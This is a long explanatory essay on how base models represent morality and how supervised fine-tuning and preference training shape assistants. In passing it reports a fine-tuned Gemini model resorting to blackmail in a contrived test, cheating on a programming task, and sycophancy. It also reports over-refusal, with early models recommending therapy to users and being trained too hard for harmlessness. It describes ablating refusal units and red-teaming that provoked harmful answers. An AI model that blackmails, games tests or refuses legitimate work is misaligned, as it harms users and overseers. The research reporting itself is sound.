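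Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to conversation, using the example of a chatbot that has to "think of" an object in a game of twenty questions. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object several times over, the model may name a different one each time. They suggest that a model's characters are likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on.

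On this view, a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered its true self. Shanahan and colleagues accept that such tricks reveal something about the base model, namely that its training text covers human behaviour "good and bad" and that it can produce unpleasant characters. But they deny that a base model has any authentic voice underneath. (The *persona selection model* extends this way of thinking to post-trained assistants.)

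There is some direct evidence for the narrowing, though it comes from a model that had already been instruction-tuned. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes giving the model a growing list of first-person statements by one persona. The researchers expressed the model's internal state as a weighted mix of directions, one for each persona, with weights summing to one. By the end of the list, the correct persona's weight averaged 0.96.

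The simulator picture describes a model's output better than its internal computation. A person can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model must factor the product to predict what comes next, which is much harder. Models also fail to keep their characters consistent. Andreas gives an example in which a version of GPT-3 writes that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then that she always made it for them as a child.

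### Three claims in one sentence

"A pretrained model has no notion of right and wrong" can mean that the training objective has no such notion, that the model doesn't represent one, or that the model has no default leanings. The mathematics supports only the first claim. If all the kind continuations were swapped with cruel ones and the probabilities stayed the same, the loss and gradient wouldn't change.

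A model trained to predict the next token may still represent something about right and wrong, even though its objective doesn't mention them. Human text is full of moral judgements, and representing whatever those judgements depend on would help the model predict them. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, for instance, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that commenters reply with standard abbreviations such as YTA ("You're The Asshole") and NTA ("Not the Asshole").

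Suppose the forum has two equally common kinds of story, and every comment gives one of these two replies. For one kind of story, 90 per cent of the comments are NTA, and for the other, 20 per cent are. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds does best by always giving NTA a probability of 0.55, for an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that can distinguish them reaches 0.41. The objective doesn't measure who was in the wrong, but a model that can predict whom people will blame has a lower loss. Because the comment comes after the story, the loss on the comment also changes how the model processes the story.

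It is less clear how much of this ordinary text contains. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked people how often their conversations touched on morality, and the average estimate was 21.5 per cent. They then recorded short snippets of 542 people's daily lives and had assistants code nearly 51,000 transcripts. Only 4.7 per cent had moral content, as did 2.2 per cent of some 112,000 Facebook posts analysed by computer. Even that count is generous, since the category of care included a speaker telling someone "I love you".

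These figures weaken the objection less than they seem to. Novels, court reports, sermons and newspaper columns probably contain more moral judgement than small talk does. Even a small share of a huge corpus is also a lot of text. If 2.2 per cent of the first 20 trillion tokens for Soofi S had moral content, that would be 440 billion tokens, more than all of K2-Horizon's SFT data.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some evidence that models draw on such text. The researchers searched an open model's training data for phrases that matched its answers to moral questions. Most matches were in pretraining text, especially large web collections, although non-English answers drew more on later stages. A matching phrase doesn't prove that the model learned the judgement there. Stronger evidence comes from inside the models. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021)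 reports a "moral direction" in an early pretrained model, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several separate directions that emerge from next-token prediction alone.

But a model can represent a judgement without acting on it. One that predicts "You're The Asshole" under a story about a cruel landlord can use the same knowledge to write a convincing cruel landlord.

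A base model has default leanings because it learns to match the proportions in its training text. In the example, a model with no information about the writer gives "welcomed" a probability of 0.6. The developer can change that leaning by changing the mixture of documents, without touching the formula. If a filter removes half of the hostile documents, 60 friendly and 20 hostile ones remain, and the best prediction for "welcomed" becomes 0.75. Training twice on the friendly documents instead has the same effect.

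Most prompts have no exact match in the training mixture, so counting documents can't determine the best prediction. The loss determines the best prediction only for text like that in the mixture, and two models with the same loss on such text could respond quite differently to an unfamiliar question. janus lists this as an open problem, and it is a good reason to test how models behave instead of inferring their behavior from the training objective.

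How often each word appears also depends on how the program draws tokens. Many programs divide the scores by a number called the *temperature* before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example writes "welcomed" 60 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it does so 69 per cent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, it almost always does. A tester who sees only the most probable answer could easily conclude that the model never writes that newcomers should be expelled.

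## Testing what a base model knows about right and wrong, and what it does

A base model may not answer the question "Is it wrong to steal medicine for a dying child?", just as it may not answer a factual question like "Are bats blind?" Even a clear "No" could be the opinion of a character in a story. Researchers who want to know what a base model has learned about right and wrong therefore mostly avoid asking it directly.

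### Tests for a model that only continues text

One way to test what a base model knows about right and wrong is to give it an unfinished sentence and read the probabilities of the next word. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is". They added up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "good" and "acceptable", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. Then they changed "Comforting" to "Mocking" and repeated the calculation. If approving words got 0.40 and disapproving words 0.05 after the first phrase, and 0.10 and 0.30 after the second, the scores would be 0.35 and −0.20. The gap of 0.55 would measure how strongly the model favours comforting over mocking.

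This only works if the model expects a judgement next, but the next word after a phrase about comforting a child could just as well be "exhausting". Liga and colleagues therefore put two example sentences before the test phrase, one about a sunny day that ends in "good" and one about a flat tyre that ends in "bad". In one small model, this raised the total probability of judgement words from 2–16 per cent to 31–63 per cent. Longer tests also begin with worked examples, usually about five.

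When the possible answers are whole phrases, a program computes how probable the model finds each one and picks the highest. But every extra token lowers the probability of a phrase, which counts against long answers. Suppose a test asks what Maya should do with a wallet she found in the street:

| Score | "Keep it" | "Take it to the police station" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | −4.2 | −8.7 |
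| The same, divided by the number of characters | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Log-probability minus that of the same words without the question (−6.2 and −13.0) | 2.0 | 4.3 |

By the first score the model's answer is to keep the wallet, and by the other two it is to hand it in.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test method can affect results. Six small Norwegian models were tested with two reasonable methods. In one, the model saw only the question, and a program scored each full answer. In the other, the prompt listed the answers and the model had to supply a letter. The scoring also differed in several other ways. The two methods gave different results about which model was better for 12 of the 15 possible pairs, and the model that came first by one method came last by the other. These were tests of general language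 ability, but anyone who builds a moral test has to make the same choices. Qian and colleagues recommend using several differently worded prompts and five worked examples. They found that scoring full answers suits small models, while letters become more competitive as models grow.

Other methods examine the model's activations. A probe can show that some property is readable from the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations, for instance by adding or removing a direction, and checking whether the output changes. The steering experiments with 4chan text added a direction.

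### How a test can mislead

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's wrong answer is poor evidence of ignorance, because pretraining doesn't train the model to answer correctly. A good textbook may print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and a model may continue a question in the same way. They also gave 13 base models thousands of prompts like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore". Most of the models usually continued "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow. They also usually completed the valid version correctly, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the models may produce both results simply by copying the half of the "if" sentence not yet repeated. If so, a right answer is no better evidence of what a model knows than a wrong one. A model that writes "wrong" after "Stealing is" may have learned only that the two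 words often occur together, so careful moral tests use pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two.

Chat formats cause cruder failures. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that one small Qwen base model produced gibberish when its prompt contained the special markers of a chat. All the base models tested in *ContractBench* (2026), including Qwen 3.5 9B, scored zero on a test of AI agents in which every task requires tool calls. The paper treats this as evidence that the skill comes from post-training. But *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same base model fixed 22 to 33 per cent of real software bugs on the first try, depending on the software around it, when given a plain-text format and the first few steps of another model's attempt. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't comparable, but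 a zero in the wrong format doesn't mean a model is incapable.

Questions addressed to "you" are also hard to interpret. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sampled 42,500 continuations from a small base model called Pythia, using questions such as "Are you conscious?" in several framings. Only 62 contained a first-person description of an AI, and all of those were accidental. The model mostly wrote replies from human characters, such as a person being interviewed. A base model's answer to "Would you steal?" therefore probably tells us about whichever character the prompt suggests.

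Newer base models often reply like an assistant because their training text already includes assistant text, such as the instruction data in Soofi S and A.X K2. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in different collections. It never occurs in the Pile, an older corpus on which Pythia trained, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer web-based corpus. In a collection of SFT examples, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion. That collection has only about 0.65 billion tokens, against Dolma's 2.6 trillion, yet it contains the phrase more than twice as many times. Even a small amount of such data in pretraining could therefore teach a base model an assistant's stock phrases. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats the older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because nobody can rule out that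 Llama or Mistral trained on other models' output.

### Moral directions before post-training

With those cautions, there is decent evidence that base models represent moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. It uses a theory from psychology that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios, subtracted the average for a contrasting set, and took the result as that foundation's direction. Then they gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along the direction.

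In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the moral posts scored higher than a baseline of ordinary social norms. The gap between the two groups ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 times their spread.

That was a low bar, though. The researchers also report an AUC above 0.55 in every case. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline post, so guessing would give 0.50. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, even the largest distance, 0.71, would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.69. The researchers also picked the best layer for each combination, which makes the numbers look better than if they had chosen a layer in advance. However, they derived the directions from tidy scenarios and tested them on messy posts, which is harder than testing on more scenarios. The result is good evidence that next-token prediction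 produces some moral structure, though it does little to show that this structure separates moral posts sharply from baseline ones.

Post-training changed this structure, but not in a consistent way. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model, while all five distances fell in the smallest Qwen model.

The steering results are stronger. The researchers added each direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, this time including the post-trained models, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. These directions can therefore affect a model's answers, but one that raises the fairness score might do so by changing something much broader, such as approval.

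### Theft, bad manners and ugly murals

Liga and colleagues tested for this with three kinds of phrase pairs. In some pairs, the phrases differ morally, like comforting and mocking a child. In others, they differ by another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The rest don't concern anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They ran these through 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models.

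They focused on *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each pair, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how far the model's verdict moved. A head's share is its effect divided by the total for all heads. If ten heads had a combined share of 30 per cent on moral pairs and 20 per cent on the other normative pairs, the ratio would be 1.5, which would suggest that those heads specialise in morality.

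The ten heads in each model that had looked most moral in an earlier search contributed about as much to judging a tactless guest as to judging a cruel one. The average ratio was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". On moral scenarios from ETHICS, a test that other researchers had written, removing these heads took away 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

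The models could still tell the standards apart. Liga and colleagues showed them five examples, then had them complete the phrase "is a matter of". In 81 to 92 per cent of cases, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen. But this knowledge had little influence on the verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the information about the moral standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11 per cent.

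This changes how to read the steering results. Liga and colleagues found a single direction that shifts moral verdicts, other verdicts on conduct, and verdicts on mere things. A base model seems to have a general sense of what people call good and bad, and a separate, mostly unused record of which kind of good or bad it is. The model has no separate mechanism for morality, but it still has a notion of right and wrong in a fairly ordinary sense, and some psychologists describe human moral judgement in much the same way.

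### Moral labels without human labels

If a base model already knows something about right and wrong, it should be possible to get that knowledge out without teaching the model anything. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, where four base models had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false.

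The program starts with a few random labels, then proposes a label for one claim at a time and checks how well the model can predict each label from all the others. Given claims that theft and lying are fine, each labelled "false", the model should give "false" a high probability for a claim that cheating is fine. The program also penalises contradictions, and it usually keeps a change only if it improves the total score. The search uses no human labels.

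The resulting labels for every model matched people's judgements on at least 81 per cent of about 2,000 claims from a collection called Norm Bank. Without the search, the smaller Llama model scored barely above chance and the larger one about 75 per cent. On the everyday morality questions in ETHICS, the smaller Llama rose from 65 to 86 per cent and Mistral 7B from 67 to 96 per cent. Gains were much smaller on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, where the same models reached only 60 per cent.

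The third test combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models got 11.97 per cent wrong on average, chat models 9.85 per cent, and the new method 4.1 per cent. Some of these errors may not reflect prejudice, because such statements are false in parts of the world. Every model made far fewer errors when the statements said "should have" instead of "have".

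It is unclear how much of this was moral knowledge that the search uncovered. The model predicts each label with many other labelled claims in view, and these examples alone would help a base model with the format. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't compare the method with a base model that had human-labelled examples in its prompt, so the two effects are hard to separate. The models may also have seen some of the test material, since part of ETHICS comes from r/AmItheAsshole. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the method, cites the near-chance scores of Llama base models on its own tests as one sign that they hadn't memorised those tests. This is weak evidence, because an unfamiliar format also produces near-chance scores. The moral judgements would come from pretraining under either explanation, but only prior exposure to the test material would make them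 less general than they look.

### What base models write

A model that can identify cruel remarks may still make them. The classic test for this is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It supplied one of the two sets of prompts in the 4chan experiment. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a set of 99,442 sentence fragments from real web pages. A model continues each fragment, and the Perspective tool scores the result for toxicity. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Large gave toxic continuations 63.9 per cent of the time on a hard subset. *TriEval* (2026) points out that Perspective can change between versions, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

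Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran newer models on a similar test and included some post-trained versions:

| Model | Toxic prompts: base | Toxic prompts: post-trained | Other prompts: base | Other prompts: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 62.79% | 20.33% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 79.26% | 21.67% | 4.67% |

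Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because they exceed the *maximum* scores in the same results (0.84 for the Llama base model on toxic prompts). They are more likely the share of outputs above some threshold, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact values. The prompt affects toxicity more than post-training does. A base model given abusive text almost always continues with abuse, as we would expect from its training loss.

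### Refusals

A base model can refuse harmful requests without being fine-tuned to do so. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions, laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48 per cent on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests.

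Newer figures vary a lot by model. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeEvo* that the base version of Llama 3 8B refused 48.04 per cent of harmful requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35.15 per cent and Mistral 7B refused 15.63 per cent. They also searched each model for a small set of units that produces refusals, and found one containing less than 1 per cent of the units searched. On another set of harmful requests, switching these units off nearly eliminated refusals and raised compliance from 33 to 48 per cent to 88 to 91 per cent, depending on the model. Switching off random units had a much smaller effect. But repeated searches of the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26 per cent, so there is no single refusal module.

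Leaked chatbot transcripts probably help explain why recent base models refuse harmful requests, but they can't be the whole explanation. Kissane and colleagues also tested the first LLaMA model, whose web text predates ChatGPT, and it refused about half of the requests, though more bluntly than a chatbot would. One commenter on their post wasn't surprised, because assistants commonly refuse harmful instructions. Another agreed, and added that a base model would probably make a "henchman" much less scrupulous. Nobody in the discussion tested the henchman, but another result also suggests that the role a model is given affects whether it refuses. A comment reports that a larger Pythia model refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a bare layout and all of them after an opening line about a helpful, polite assistant.

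Many of those refusals were claims of not understanding the request or being unable to carry it out, not moral objections. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into exact refusal rates, since small edits to a prompt can change them a lot. Different pretraining text can presumably change them too.

### Representing a norm and acting on it

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in several of these studies, has a measurable direction for each of the five moral foundations. With the right procedure, it reaches 86 per cent accuracy on everyday moral questions. The same model continued nearly every toxic prompt with more toxic text. These results are compatible because recognising an insult helps a model predict the next one.

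This knowledge can also affect what a base model does. In two of the three base models that Kissane and colleagues studied, removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests stopped almost all refusals. The effect of the knowledge depends on the prompt. Recognising harm makes a refusal more likely when the prompt is laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but if the prompt is an abusive forum thread, recognising the abuse makes the model more likely to continue it.

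Post-training strengthens the connection between recognising harm and refusing, but further training can weaken it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and were then trained further on harmless data. In 84 of 138 cases, the share of harmful requests they complied with rose by at least ten percentage points, although probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who checked only whether the model still recognised harm would have missed the change.

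## Showing the model good answers: supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the assistant the model's default character instead of one of many that a prompt can bring out.

### The loss on an answer

For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

loss = −[ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)] / n

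This is the pretraining loss with the prompt's tokens left out, or "masked". The answer usually ends with a special end-of-turn token, and the model learns to stop because that token counts as a target.

Masking excludes much of a long conversation from the loss. In their data for Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues masked system instructions, user turns and tool output, which left 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens in the loss. They count the loss token by token, so long answers have more influence than short ones. Mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 18.8 per cent of the samples but 49.1 per cent of the tokens in the loss. General chat, where an assistant's manners and opinions are most likely to show, makes up 12.2 per cent.

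The loss only measures how well the model predicts one particular wording, so a low loss doesn't mean the model writes good answers. Ouyang and colleagues went through InstructGPT's demonstrations 16 times. The loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, yet people preferred the models that had trained for longer. For Rufus-Air, the training loss fell from 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.34 at the end of the third, but test scores had already levelled off during the first. Chang and colleagues therefore continued with a version from the second pass.

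### What a demonstration can't express

A demonstration's implicit verdict covers one answer and gives no information about the answers that nobody wrote.

Suppose the prompt is "Are bats blind?" and the demonstration is "Bats are not blind." For the first token, the model gives "Bats" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.30 and "Yes" 0.20. The gradients for their scores are −0.70, +0.30 and +0.20, so the training step raises the score for "Bats" and lowers the other two. It lowers "No" more than "Yes", even though "No" could have started a good answer, because the model had given "No" a higher probability.

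A demonstration doesn't record why somebody thought the answer was good. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful answer to a dangerous question could therefore have been used as a good example in training and then rated as bad in the evaluation.

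### Who writes the answers

InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning dataset had 12,725 prompts. Labellers wrote 11,295 of them and customers wrote 1,430. The contractors who wrote the answers had passed a screening test. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and write careful answers to delicate prompts.

The prompts were less varied than their number suggests. A labeller often wrote one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers made several training examples from it by changing which pairs served as context. This probably helps explain why the answers were so short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers'. The answers totalled about 0.56 million tokens.

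Rufus-Air used about 700 times as many examples and nearly 50,000 times as many answer tokens. Chang and colleagues combined 17 public datasets instead of paying people to write the examples. Many of the answers come from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2, several versions of Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. People still make judgements at this stage, but mostly about which datasets to trust and which examples to filter out.

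The model that writes the answers, called the *teacher*, can pass on habits that nobody meant to teach. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different teachers' answers to 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo, an open model. After training on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. After training on Olmo's original answers, or on answers by two Chinese models, it mostly did neither. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

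Replacing the offending examples worked much better than deleting them. Dates came up in the answers to 734 of the 10,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, the confusion about dates disappeared, but deleting the prompts left it almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. After a deletion, the model relies on what it learned from the rest of the data, while a replacement shows it a different way to respond. The researchers don't yet know which of the remaining examples cause these behaviours.

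### How quickly a model takes on a stance

SFT data can change a model's opinions, even though most of it isn't written to teach them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured this with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They adapted the questions from prompts by people in 75 countries and left out purely factual ones. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

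At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over all the answers on a topic. If the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the *drift* would be 0.20. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

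They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, while Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. For the smaller Llama model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but it raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

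The datasets themselves explain most of this difference. Among the WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3 per cent were neutral. In a sample of those neutral conversations, 62 per cent were refusals to take a position and only 38 per cent discussed both sides. In Alpaca, 67 per cent of the related examples were supportive. (Some of that support may be a general habit of agreeing, which makes SFT one possible source of sycophancy.)

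WildChat had nearly its full effect on the smaller Llama model after 9 per cent of the training steps, or roughly 500 steps and 64,000 conversations. The researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, so the change may have been faster. Part of it may have come from the model learning to answer questions at all, so the change is better evidence about the final model than about the base model.

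### What preference training changed afterwards

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on comparisons from two standard public datasets and concluded that this changed the models' values very little. They used DPO, its variant SimPO, and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

The paper's own numbers are less clear-cut. With one of the datasets, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, about half of WildChat's effect on neutrality and slightly more than Alpaca's effect on support. A fairer summary is that ordinary preference training changed stances less than the strongest SFT dataset did.

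Their explanation for the smaller changes is convincing, though. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration are mildly in favour, a preference for the clearer one teaches the model almost nothing about which side to take.

To test this explanation, they had another model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data, and the opposing answer throughout the other. The table shows the change in the probability of the preferred stance for the smaller Llama model, after SFT on WildChat.

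| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

DPO can clearly override what SFT established if the gap between the answers is wide enough. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards a stance that was rare after SFT. This fits the result for opposition to immigration, but opposition to abortion rose by 0.90 and became the model's usual answer.

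The differences between the methods are less certain. DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times that of the other two methods, and this may explain some of its larger effect. The claim that PPO preserves the values from SFT also fails for the models trained on Alpaca, where PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54. That figure is uncertain too, because the paper reports identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models on every topic, and at least one set is probably a copying error.

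Similar evidence comes from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. Both versions scored about the same on moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had expected the later stages to matter more, and they warn that other model families may not work the same way.

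Reinforcement learning can still matter for a model's conduct despite these results. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which had already been through post-training, and GPT-3.5's refusals carried over to Llama. If a teacher model acquired a habit through reinforcement learning, SFT can pass that habit on to the next model. An experiment that compares only the stages of the new model's training would then make SFT look like the source of judgements that originally came from somebody's comparisons of answers.

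### Format or knowledge

SFT can change a model's answers quickly, which raises the question of how much it teaches. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.

To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They selected 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. People then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. These raters judged the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases, and generally preferred them to those of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca's 52,000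 examples. This was impressive for so little data, but people comparing chat answers may be judging style more than ability.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 14.7 per cent of them, while the same base model solved 46.5 per cent when trained on 1,000 mathematics examples instead. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24 per cent of the time.

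They also sorted the mistakes by type. Errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling as they added thousands more. Across several tasks, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

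Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a measurement:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a few extra parameters. The model itself and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model allows short programs to do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

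A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2 per cent. Without such help, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent, so a few hundred bytes can unlock a lot of ability. A 151-kilobyte program raised the same model's score only to 78.4 per cent, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. A smaller model's score kept improving until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the models tested reached their best scores with almost no help, although their post-training data had included GSM8K's training material.

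Vergara-Browne and colleagues see these results as support for the hypothesis, and by their definition of it, they are right. The results are also compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy keeps improving with more data. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) similarly suggests that, in a model with 1 billion parameters, minimal SFT teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence from inside models, which also mostly favours the view that SFT brings out existing abilities.

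Chang and colleagues, by contrast, call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 84.2 per cent for the official post-trained version of the same base model. They didn't report the base model's own score, so we can't tell from this comparison whether SFT created new abilities or brought out existing ones. Even an ability learned in pretraining may have come from examples of good answers if the pretraining data included hundreds of billions of tokens of demonstrations, as it did for Soofi S.

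Few of these experiments test conduct. LIMA's training set included 13 carefully written refusals or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues didn't report results without those 13 examples, and an untuned LLaMA model in Kissane and colleagues' later test already refused about half of the harmful requests. The prompts differed, but the 13 examples quite possibly added little.

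## Turning people's comparisons into a reward

A demonstration shows only a good answer, whereas a comparison also marks another answer as worse. To collect comparisons, a developer has a model write several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and asks someone to choose between them. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

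### Collecting the choices

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to each prompt. The labellers gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 33,207 training prompts produced between 0.2 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. The pairs overlap heavily: when there are nine answers, each answer appears in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

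*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. At each turn the worker saw two answers, picked one and continued the conversation with it. In one task, workers asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* answer. The main datasets had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

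Having workers pick the more harmful answer made it easier to explore how badly the model could behave, but made the data worse for training. The conversations got nastier as they went on, so the data had few examples of a thoughtful reply to somebody who keeps asking for something harmful. Some early models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness, where a plain refusal already scores well, and too little for helpfulness. They recommend asking workers to pick the best answer instead.

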